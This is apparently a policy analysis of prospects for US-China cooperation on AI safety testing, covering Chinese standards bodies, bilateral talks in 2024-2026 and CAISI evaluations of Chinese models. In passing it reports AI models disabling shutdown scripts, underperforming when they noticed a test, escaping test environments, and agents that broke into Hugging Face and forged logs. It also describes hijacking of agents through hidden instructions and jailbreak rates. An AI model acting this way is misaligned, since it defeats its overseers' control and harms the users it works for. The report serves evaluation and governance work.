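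On 20 March 2026 TC260 announced a new working group on AI safety standards, according to Trivium China's *China establishes dedicated working group for AI safety standards* (2026). Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory chairs the group, and Wei Kai of CAICT is a vice-chair. The other vice-chairs come from the national computer emergency team (CNCERT), a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security (the police ministry), and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou suggested at the first meeting exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results.

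This proposal is more ambitious than parallel testing, because recognising a Chinese result would mean that CAISI accepted the score without repeating the test. CAISI would be unlikely to do that until the two sides had compared many tests. But the proposal came from the chair of an official standards group, so it is better evidence of Chinese interest than a professor's speech abroad.

The group has grown quickly. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that more than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended the group's meeting in May and discussed 16 proposed national standards. A meeting that large is unsuitable for discussing a dangerous test result, and the police ministry's presence in the leadership would worry American security officials. CAISI could more easily talk to Zhou and a few drafters of a particular standard, much as Elmgren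 and Guest recommended for TC260 in 2024.

CNCERT is now a candidate too. On 18 May 2026 it announced a programme to test the cybersecurity of AI, guided by the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative on AI cybersecurity testing* (2026). Six weeks later the State Council called for better rules on testing and certification. Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) concluded that Beijing was preparing to control the release of new models. If so, the government will need an organisation that can fail a model, and that organisation would resemble a national testing agency more than CnAISDA does. This would be a change from the approach that the legal scholar Zhang Linghan described in an interview summarised by ChinAI. Under that approach,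 the rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming and rely mostly on researchers' ethics and prompt reports to the government.

### What would a Chinese tester measure?

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework gives the official list of dangers. TC260 and CNCERT released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025 under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance. The framework isn't binding, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) expected it to foreshadow technical standards and possibly regulations.

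Version 2.0 introduced five grades of risk: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the grade depends on where people use the AI, how intelligent it is and how widely it is deployed. The same model might therefore be a low risk when it translates menus and a major risk when it helps to run a power grid. CAISI's tests for cyber and biological dangers mostly start from what a model can do, regardless of who uses it. Both approaches consider how intelligent a model is, so it would make most sense to compare scores on that criterion.

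The dangers in TC260's framework look familiar. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the framework names both help with weapons of mass destruction and rogue replication, in which an AI system copies itself beyond its operators' control.

TC260 replaced version 2.0 of its AI safety governance framework after a year. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports the release of version 3.0 on 14 September 2026 and lists a research centre and a data centre of the Cyberspace Administration among the organisations that worked on it. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sorts risks into those inside the technology, those from its use, and wider effects on society, including AI escaping human control.

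One passage from TC260 could almost serve as an agenda for a meeting with CAISI. It describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, models that deliberately did worse once they noticed a test, and models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. TC260 warns that such behaviour makes safety evaluations less reliable. Its examples come from industry reports rather than its own tests, but the passage shows that an official Chinese body takes this problem seriously.

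Other entries would be harder to discuss. The framework counts the output of illegal information as a danger, and Chinese law defines such information far more broadly than American law does. Its supply chain risks include the use of export controls by "individual countries" to block others' access to chips and software. This clearly refers to the United States, so trying to adopt the whole framework as a shared vocabulary would begin with an argument about American trade policy.

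In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which is more technical than TC260's list. It sets out how to monitor and manage risks from the most capable models, while TC260's list covers AI in general. The two organisations then used the framework to analyse a range of Chinese and foreign models. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese work had rarely covered risks such as strategic deception, autonomous research and weapons before. A tester from CAISI would recognise most of these subjects and could ask the Shanghai team to explain a particular score.

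Concordia AI has continued its monitoring. According to headlines in its *AI Safety in China* newsletter, safeguards against misuse were improving in early 2026 while safety against loss of control stagnated, and several models had crossed a key risk threshold by August. The monitoring is independent, so its results are evidence of what Chinese specialists can measure rather than of what the government accepts.

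### Is CnAISDA a working institute or a face for foreigners?

In 2025 there was a strong case that CnAISDA existed mainly to represent China to foreigners. It launched abroad, had a website only in English and ran no tests. Singer and colleagues concluded that the government probably supported it mainly to take part in global discussions. An October 2025 article in AI Frontiers repeated most of this, but the same three people wrote it, so it adds little independent support. They also found the arrangement somewhat useful, because foreign institutes finally had a known place to bring their questions.

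CnAISDA's activity in 2026 has been more technical. In March its experts joined CAICT and I-AIIG in a meeting with the Safe AI Forum, a foreign organisation whose researchers presented work on verifying compliance with agreements on extreme AI risks (I-AIIG, 2026). On 18 July it organised a closed-door workshop in Shanghai on evaluation, standards and cooperation, with more than 70 participants. Yao presented Tsinghua's progress in automating the evaluation of frontier models. A researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a "maturity model" for AI safety, a subject also among TC260's priorities for the year.

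I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) adds that participants discussed the mutual recognition of standards and the proper role of AI safety institutes. It says CnAISDA will continue to advance research on evaluation. Yet the tests and methods it describes belong to Tsinghua and the Shanghai laboratory, and it mentions no model that CnAISDA has evaluated. The sceptics are still right that CnAISDA is not a testing institute, but it has become a better convener than they could have known in 2025, because it can bring the people who do the testing together with foreigners.

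CnAISDA may also have more influence in China than its lack of staff suggests. Zhou and Wei, two of its leading figures, also help to lead TC260's new working group, so a method that CAISI's staff explained to them at a CnAISDA workshop could end up in a Chinese standard. But this influence would depend on two people's roles at TC260, and would end if they lost interest or moved on.

### An agency facing a network

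Asia Society describes a gap between expertise and authority in Washington. China has a similar gap, and the organisations involved also answer to different superiors. CAICT and CCID belong to the industry ministry, while TC260 works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. A promise by CnAISDA to keep a test secret would therefore offer little protection unless each member that saw the test made the same promise.

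If CAISI wanted to compare methods for measuring biological uplift, CnAISDA could host the meeting and the Shanghai AI Laboratory could send people who have run such tests. That might be enough if both sides used published material. But before sharing an unpublished finding about a Chinese model, CAISI would need to know which of CnAISDA's eight members would see it, who could order the developer to act, and whether the Cyberspace Administration would hear of it. CAISI would have to settle those points with the Chinese government, because CnAISDA, a network reached through Tsinghua, can't settle them on its own.

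## What contact has there been so far?

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. Those talks lapsed, and the two governments resumed them in 2026 with more senior officials and broader promises. The agreement on AI that they published in September 2026 mentions neither CAISI nor CnAISDA. Specialists outside government have met more often than officials and have discussed in more detail the questions that testers would need to settle.

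### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The Geneva meeting took place on 14 May 2024. According to the Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, rather than the agencies that usually negotiate technical AI questions. The science ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning agency and the internet regulator had supporting roles. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American side and brought senior officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies.

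China sent mainly people who manage relations with the United States to the meeting, while Washington sent people who manage the security risks of technology. Geopolitechs compares the Chinese approach to past climate talks, which had a technical purpose but also helped to steady the relationship. The mismatch between the delegations probably contributed to how little the meeting achieved. China also had no AI safety institute to send, since CnAISDA was not created until nine months later.

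At the meeting, the Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, especially the export controls on chips. China also wanted the United Nations to have the central role in writing global rules, which the United States did not endorse. The talks ended without a joint statement, a shared project or any new rules, but both governments called the talks constructive and said they wanted to continue.

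The only agreement of that period was between the presidents. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, and the White House announced that both had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs describes this as the first time the two countries' leaders had formally ruled out letting AI decide on a nuclear strike.

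The promise to keep a person in charge of nuclear forces was narrow and included no way to check compliance. It also gave AI testers no role, because testing a commercial model would not reveal whether a country was keeping the promise. But a year later, under a different American president, experts from both countries used it as the starting point for a discussion of AI and nuclear weapons.

### The lapse and the return of the subject

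The two governments did not hold a second Geneva meeting before Biden left office in January 2025. Many observers expected Trump to restart the talks, but Geopolitechs found his administration lukewarm. For more than a year, the two governments' negotiations about AI were mostly about chips and computing power.

Interest revived in spring 2026 after Anthropic produced Claude Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. In a television interview at the time of Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Bessent linked Mythos to talks with China, though he didn't say it had caused them. He described the model as a sudden jump in power and expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google. He then said that the "two A.I. superpowers are going to start talking" about best practices, so that non-state actors would not get hold of such models.

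Bessent also gave a reason that has less to do with safety, saying the United States could have the discussion because China, though advanced, was substantially behind. An American official who holds that view might find it harder to talk about guardrails if Chinese models caught up.

Trump's state visit lasted from 13 to 15 May and was the first by an American president in nine years, according to Fudan University (2026). Asked afterwards whether he and Xi had agreed on guardrails, Trump said they had talked about it, that it was hard to do while competing, and that "we want to have some guardrails". This was not much of a commitment. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, said the two leaders had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House had not yet formally announced one.

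DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of expert comments, treated the promise of the new channels as uncertain. However, the Beijing visit gave officials a date to work towards. *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), a White House fact sheet released two days later, announced that Xi would come to Washington in the autumn.

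### What each side wanted to discuss

By early September, the two governments were preparing their first talks devoted solely to AI during Trump's second presidency. Chen (2026) reported the plans in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, citing anonymous sources briefed on them. The United States wanted to cooperate on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI. It had also floated asking American and Chinese AI companies to "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks.

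Washington worried that a Chinese company would soon build a model as good at hacking as Mythos. It also worried about distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of someone else's. In June Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, had accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable. The dispute over distillation is about property, so it would be a bad subject for a meeting of testers.

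In preparatory meetings, Chinese officials had repeatedly stressed the importance of the AI talks, which they saw as a major result for the leaders' summit. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Chen that the officials also doubted that the United States regulated its most advanced models enough. That doubt had gained some weight in July, when nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face and forged logs to hide what they had done.

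The two sides thus shared an interest in preventing attacks by AI, and each thought the other's models were the more likely source. A technical exchange could help, since a tester can measure how well a model hacks without deciding which country is more to blame.

However, planning for the talks started with senior officials rather than testers. Chen named as possible participants He Lifeng, Bessent, Kratsios, China's science minister Yin Hejun, and Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Communist Party's seven-person top committee who coordinates technology policy. Kratsios and Yin had already met that week at a G20 innovation meeting in North Carolina. Officials of that rank can approve an exchange of tests, but they would need to bring others to carry it out.

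### The New York talks of 20 September

Bessent and He met on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) reported that the talks covered trade and AI. They were the eighth round of the trade consultations, and China's Commerce Ministry described the AI part as the first AI dialogue under that mechanism. The earlier Geneva talks do not contradict this description, because they took place outside the trade consultations.

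Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. The Chinese account of the Geneva talks had used two of these adjectives, so they reveal little. The Commerce Ministry listed what the round had covered on trade, including mutual tariff cuts and new councils for trade and investment, but on AI it reported only that the dialogue had happened. Bessent had pushed for an incident channel that weekend, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

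Since the Geneva meeting, the talks had moved from diplomats and security officials to the people in charge of the economy. This gave the talks more powerful sponsors, because He Lifeng is a vice-premier and Bessent has regular access to Trump. It also tied them to a negotiation about tariffs, chips and rare earths, so a quarrel over any of those could delay a meeting about AI safety.

### The two texts from Washington

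Xi's state visit ended on Friday, 25 September. The White House published its list of results late that night, and China published its own on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the AI passages from both. The passages agree in substance but differ in several details.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
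| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral channel for SI incidents, to be set up | A bilateral channel for AI incidents, to be set up |

The two sides differ most visibly on the name. The White House announced that both had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", as Berkowitz reported, but the Chinese government still called it AI in its own English text. This is harmless as long as both mean the same technology. In the research literature, however, superintelligence means a system far more capable than any human, which most of today's models are not. Specialists drafting a shared definition of an incident would have to make clear that "SI incidents" include accidents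 with ordinary models.

The difference over the date is small but could matter to anyone judging whether the governments kept their promise. Unlike "in November", "by November" would also allow an earlier meeting, and a US Treasury spokesperson had said at the start of September that the two sides might meet in October. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) followed the Chinese wording and announced the next round for November.

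The texts' similarities matter more for a technical channel. Both governments promised to exchange views, but neither text mentions testing, evaluation or standards, or specifies which agency on either side would take part. Neither text defines an incident, and Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other.

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found no major breakthroughs at the summit that produced the AI agreement. The two presidents also extended their trade truce by two months. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, thought the emphasis on working-level contacts could make the relationship more stable than personal diplomacy alone. Any such benefit for AI depends on whether those contacts include people who work on it.

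### What officials planned for November

On 28 September a reporter asked Guo whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI globally. Guo answered that China wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel, while staying in contact with Washington through the dialogue "and other channels", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China had taken the same position on the United Nations in 2024.

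The best public guide to the Chinese agenda is *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. People connected with the Chinese negotiators told the account that time had been very short in September, so the two countries planned to leave specific questions until November. The article set out three directions for the talks.

- The two sides would work out how to classify and grade AI risks. They would need to agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control.
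- They would settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if one side failed to report.
- They would place AI in a broader framework, with China fully involved and more countries heard.

The article doesn't prove that the American side had accepted this agenda, but a state-linked account would be unlikely to publish such a list if Beijing opposed it. Grading risks is also technical work. Even if ministers agree that a "major risk" deserves attention, specialists have to decide whether a model that gives usable answers to 40 of 100 dangerous questions presents one.

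Bessent described the American plans on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected Trump's coming meeting with Xi in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (Lawder and Freifeld, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). He also warned against illusions about the differences between the countries.

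The speech went further than the September texts in one respect, because the exchange of testing practices that Bessent expected falls within CAISI's main work. He did not say that CAISI would conduct the exchange, but a CAISI official who wanted to propose comparing test methods could now cite the Treasury Secretary.

### Shenzhen, and the missing November exchange

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during that year's APEC summit. They agreed to draw up an action plan for US-China relations as a whole. Xinhua reported Xi's appeal for coordination on AI but attributed no remarks on the subject to Trump.

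The next day Bessent said that both presidents wanted humans involved in any military decision made with AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. If he is right, the two countries had extended the Lima promise from nuclear weapons to military force in general.

Bessent's account calls for some caution, partly because his wording varied from "any military decisions" to "major military actions". Most of what armed forces do every day would fall under the first description but not the second. The Chinese account of the meeting also mentions human control of AI but not the military. Xi may have agreed to exactly what Bessent described, or Bessent may have taken a general remark as a military promise. In the same interview, Bessent called American companies' technological lead the best defence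 against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. He evidently saw no contradiction between agreeing with Beijing on human control and trying to stay ahead of China technologically.

It is uncertain whether the promised November exchange took place. Neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor the report of Bessent's interview mentions a session of the AI dialogue. In a Caixin article of 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, Abiri (2026) proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A photo caption with the article still described the next dialogue as set for November. This is weak evidence that Caixin's editors had not heard of a meeting by then, since captions often repeat old wording.

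The governments may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange. Bessent had said beforehand that Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. But the presidents' few sentences could not have settled the questions about grading and reporting that negotiators had put off in September. If officials held a separate session, its participants are not publicly known, so there is no evidence that CAISI or CnAISDA took part.

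### The institutes' network and the summits

China is not a member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a forum for the institutes' specialists. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, four days after Biden and Xi met in Lima. Its founding members were the United States, Britain, the European Union, France, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya.

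CAISI and a Chinese institution might copy the network's joint testing. In the network's first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same tests on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. The tests covered general knowledge, answers in several languages, and how often the model made things up. Small differences in method affected the scores. The subjects were not dangerous and anyone could download the model, so a Chinese laboratory could have run the same tests without receiving anything secret. But it would have missed the discussion afterwards of why the scores differed, which is probably the most useful part.

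China had not yet named a national body in 2024, which was a practical reason to leave it out of the network. CnAISDA's launch three months later removed or at least weakened that reason, though CnAISDA runs no tests. The network has since been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name emphasizes measurement and, like CAISI's, omits "safety". In principle, that should make it easier for countries with different politics to work together.

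The international AI summits have been more open to China. At the first, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, China and the United States both signed a declaration warning that the most advanced models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. It named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns. The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence by researchers from many countries, including both of these. The report gave Chinese and American specialists a common text to refer to, but did not commit them to any test.

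After Bletchley, the two governments rarely took the same position. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, China did not sign the ministers' statement on AI safety, though one Chinese company, Zhipu (now Z.ai), joined Western developers in promising to publish how it would handle severe risks. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the statement and the United States refused. Officials from both countries attended the summits, but this did not create regular contact between the two countries' testers.

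### Scientists' statements

Researchers have found it easier to agree than governments have. In April 2025, specialists from both countries attended a conference in Singapore that produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for AI safety. The Consensus covers how to assess a system's risks, how to build trustworthy systems, and how to monitor and control them once they are in use.

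The document's most relevant idea for a technical channel is that some safety research benefits everyone, including competitors. For example, a better way to detect that a model is hiding its abilities helps Chinese testers without making American models weaker. The document doesn't specify who should work with whom, and the researchers who endorsed it did not commit their employers or governments to anything. It would be useful mainly as a list of research topics for CAISI and a Chinese partner to choose from.

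The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in October 2023, involve fewer people and have produced stronger demands. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists proposed red lines for AI. No system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help make weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its developers. Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, now two of CnAISDA's best-known figures, both signed the proposal.

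A red line requires a test to establish that a model has crossed it. The scientists moved toward this in their later statements, calling in Shanghai in July 2025 for red lines that governments could verify. They have not produced an agreed test or score, and TC260's frameworks and CAISI's mission both come from governments that did not sign the statements. The dialogues have shown, however, that senior Chinese scientists will publicly name the same dangers as their Western colleagues.

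### Unofficial talks and their route into government

The Track 1.5 series that the Asia Society attends has previously produced proposals for political, economic, technological and cultural cooperation, according to MLex. Chen reported that Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who took part in the August 2026 meeting, wrote afterwards that the participants had discussed guardrails for AI. Chinese officials attended, so the meeting was a chance to try out ideas a few weeks before the New York talks. The published accounts don't mention any proposal on testing.

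The Track 2 dialogue between Tsinghua and Brookings has gone into much more detail. According to CISS, the experts at its 13th round, in Dubai in November 2025, used scenarios to discuss risk tiers and "loss of control", and ran exercises on the threat to national security from the rise of non-state actors and on AI systems that behave inconsistently.

Scenarios are a sensible way to compare definitions, because two experts can agree on a definition of loss of control and still disagree about how it applies to a case. Suppose a model ignores an instruction to stop, finishes its task a minute later and then shuts down normally. One expert might call this a fault and another a warning of something worse, and their disagreement would show where the tiers need clearer boundaries. CISS reports that the discussions improved mutual understanding of the terms, but it does not report an agreed definition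 or publish the tiers. As a host of the dialogue, it also has an interest in presenting the round as a success.

Some of this work may have reached the official talks. The Chinese list of topics for November 2026 began with how to grade risks and what counts as serious loss of control, which the experts had discussed in Dubai a year earlier. The overlap doesn't prove influence, since anyone writing rules for reporting incidents would soon face both questions. But Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs a Track 2 dialogue on AI, also linked the unofficial and official talks. According to one of Chen's sources, he became an important go-between before the New York talks and sounded out Chinese counterparts on American proposals.

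Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told 玉渊谭天 that the federal government might move slowly and that California could go first in building trust and a framework for cooperation. But a state can't speak for the country in foreign affairs, and California has no authority over CAISI. Mundie's route has the better record so far, because American officials have used it. It is still far from a standing link between institutions, because it depends on one person whom both sides are willing to see.

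## What has American testing of Chinese models found?

In 2026 CAISI estimated that the best Chinese open-weight models were about six to eight months behind the best American ones. The widest gaps were in hacking and programming, and the Chinese models were usually easier to misuse. CAISI could test these models without Chinese cooperation because anyone can download an open-weight model.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan instructed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counted five reports by mid-August 2026 (CNAS, 2026). NIST has since listed a sixth, on Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The table shows what the first five covered. OpenAI makes the GPT models and gpt-oss, and Anthropic makes Opus and Mythos.

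| Chinese model | Published | American models compared | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Ability, cost, hijacking, harmful requests, political narratives |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Ability, political narratives |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | Ability, cost |
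| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Mainly Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Ability, hijacking, harmful requests |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 (with the British institute) | July 2026 | The American models best at hacking | Hacking ability and safeguards |

### How far behind are the Chinese models?

The 2025 DeepSeek report used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost all of them and solved over 20% more of the programming and hacking tasks. Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI tested that November, was also weaker at hacking, solving 40% of the Cybench benchmark while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. But it slightly beat GPT-5 on problems from a Stanford mathematics tournament, with 93.1% against 91.8%.

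For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI combined its results into a single score with item response theory, a method from the study of school exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The chance is one half when ability equals difficulty and approaches one as ability rises further above difficulty. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then rescales them so that a score 400 points higher means ten times the odds of success.

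V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A lead of 460 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, so on a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, so CAISI put the lag at about eight months.

CAISI's single score gives equal weight to five subject areas, and the gap between the models varies widely among them. V4 and GPT-5.5 both got 96% on a Princeton mathematics contest, so a tester who cared only about mathematics would have found almost no gap. On PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 got 44% and GPT-5.5 got 78%. The choice of tests may help explain why the state newspaper China Daily reported a very different gap, of about 3 percent, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), since scores bunch near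 the top on tests that have become easy for all good models.

DeepSeek's own technical report rated V4 more highly than CAISI did, putting it roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the two disagreed mainly because they chose different tests. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight, because DeepSeek had an interest in choosing tests that suited V4, while CAISI fixed its list of tests before it saw the results. Two of CAISI's nine tests also used private questions that DeepSeek couldn't see. Still, a Chinese laboratory can't check the PortBench score, because CAISI keeps the tasks private.

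British results mostly support the American ones on hacking. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, a model four months older, on 70 short tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found it comparable to Opus 4.6. On longer simulated attacks, UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The evidence on hacking therefore doesn't fit The Decoder's headline on the V4 report, *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

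UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026. One test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious result is running code of the model's own choosing on the target, which the American models did on about half the tasks and K3 never did. However, K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, though the network was weakly protected and had no active defenders.

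Three weeks later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Baptista and Chen. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai attributes all the improvement over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same base model, and claims that results on building attacks more than doubled. Japan's AI safety institute also found that this ability had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The company and the institute agreed about this dangerous ability without any arrangement to compare results.

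### Which models are cheaper?

CAISI found in 2025 that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the model as GPT-5 mini. By May 2026, DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more.

V4 looks far cheaper in the British figures, where a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with V4. The British and CAISI results differ largely because they compare V4 with different American models. CAISI wanted a cost-competitive alternative, so it excluded American models that cost much more per token (a small piece of text) than V4. The British institute used the models whose hacking ability it was already comparing, whatever their price. CAISI's choice suits a company deciding what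 to buy, but the British comparison is more useful for safety because an attacker who can afford 70 attempts instead of one is more likely to succeed.

### Hijacking and harmful requests

A stranger can hijack an AI agent that manages someone's email by hiding an instruction in a message or document. The agent then follows that instruction instead of doing its user's work. In CAISI's 2025 tests, agents using R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents using leading American models. In a simulated office, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and passed on login details. DeepSeek's V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of attempts and the leading American model in none, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

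GLM-5.2 did much better nine months later. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on it, and none succeeded. CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 seemed to resist these attacks for longer than other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed American ones.

CAISI also measured how often models agree to harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. With one common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models did so for 8%. GLM-5.2 again did better and refused most of 30 malicious requests about hacking, even when CAISI used jailbreaks. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks, without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from doing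 such work either.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than American ones. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the result doesn't establish that GLM-5.2 could help someone make a weapon.

Z.ai took more visible precautions with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company delayed publishing the weights (the model's trained parameters) for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. A researcher at Concordia AI said in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) that they knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

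The precautions may not have achieved much. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but never got past those of protected Claude models. The paper was published for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, so the comparison needs some caution. But the result is consistent with CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2 and attack-building.

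### Political narratives

In the 2025 report, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. CAISI later found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of party talking points when answering in Chinese, 7% in English and a very small share in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI expanded its set of questions between the two tests, so the DeepSeek and Kimi figures aren't directly comparable.

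CAISI has a reason to measure whether a model's answers follow a government's line, since its mission includes looking for foreign influence in adversaries' systems. People who ask a model about recent history may well want to know this too. But the measure doesn't show whether the model will help write malicious software or escape its operators' control. A model that repeats party slogans could still refuse all dangerous requests. By putting both kinds of result in one report, CAISI made it easier for Chinese readers to dismiss the safety findings as politics.

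The measure doesn't appear in the reports on V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, which makes the 2026 reports a better starting point for a technical conversation. Only the first two of the five reports measured alignment with the party, though the CNAS article attributes a finding of "deep ideological alignment" to all five. CAISI called GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security mixed, so the article's claim that Chinese safeguards are "consistently weak" is too strong.

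### Are the comparisons fair?

CAISI downloaded most of the Chinese models and tested them on its own servers. It did this with DeepSeek in 2025, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025), and again with GLM-5.2. In the GLM-5.2 tests, it accessed the OpenAI and Anthropic models through online services. The testers presumably used a hosted version of Kimi K3, because the first results came out four days before the date by which Moonshot had promised the weights. They said the hosting arrangement limited which tests they could run.

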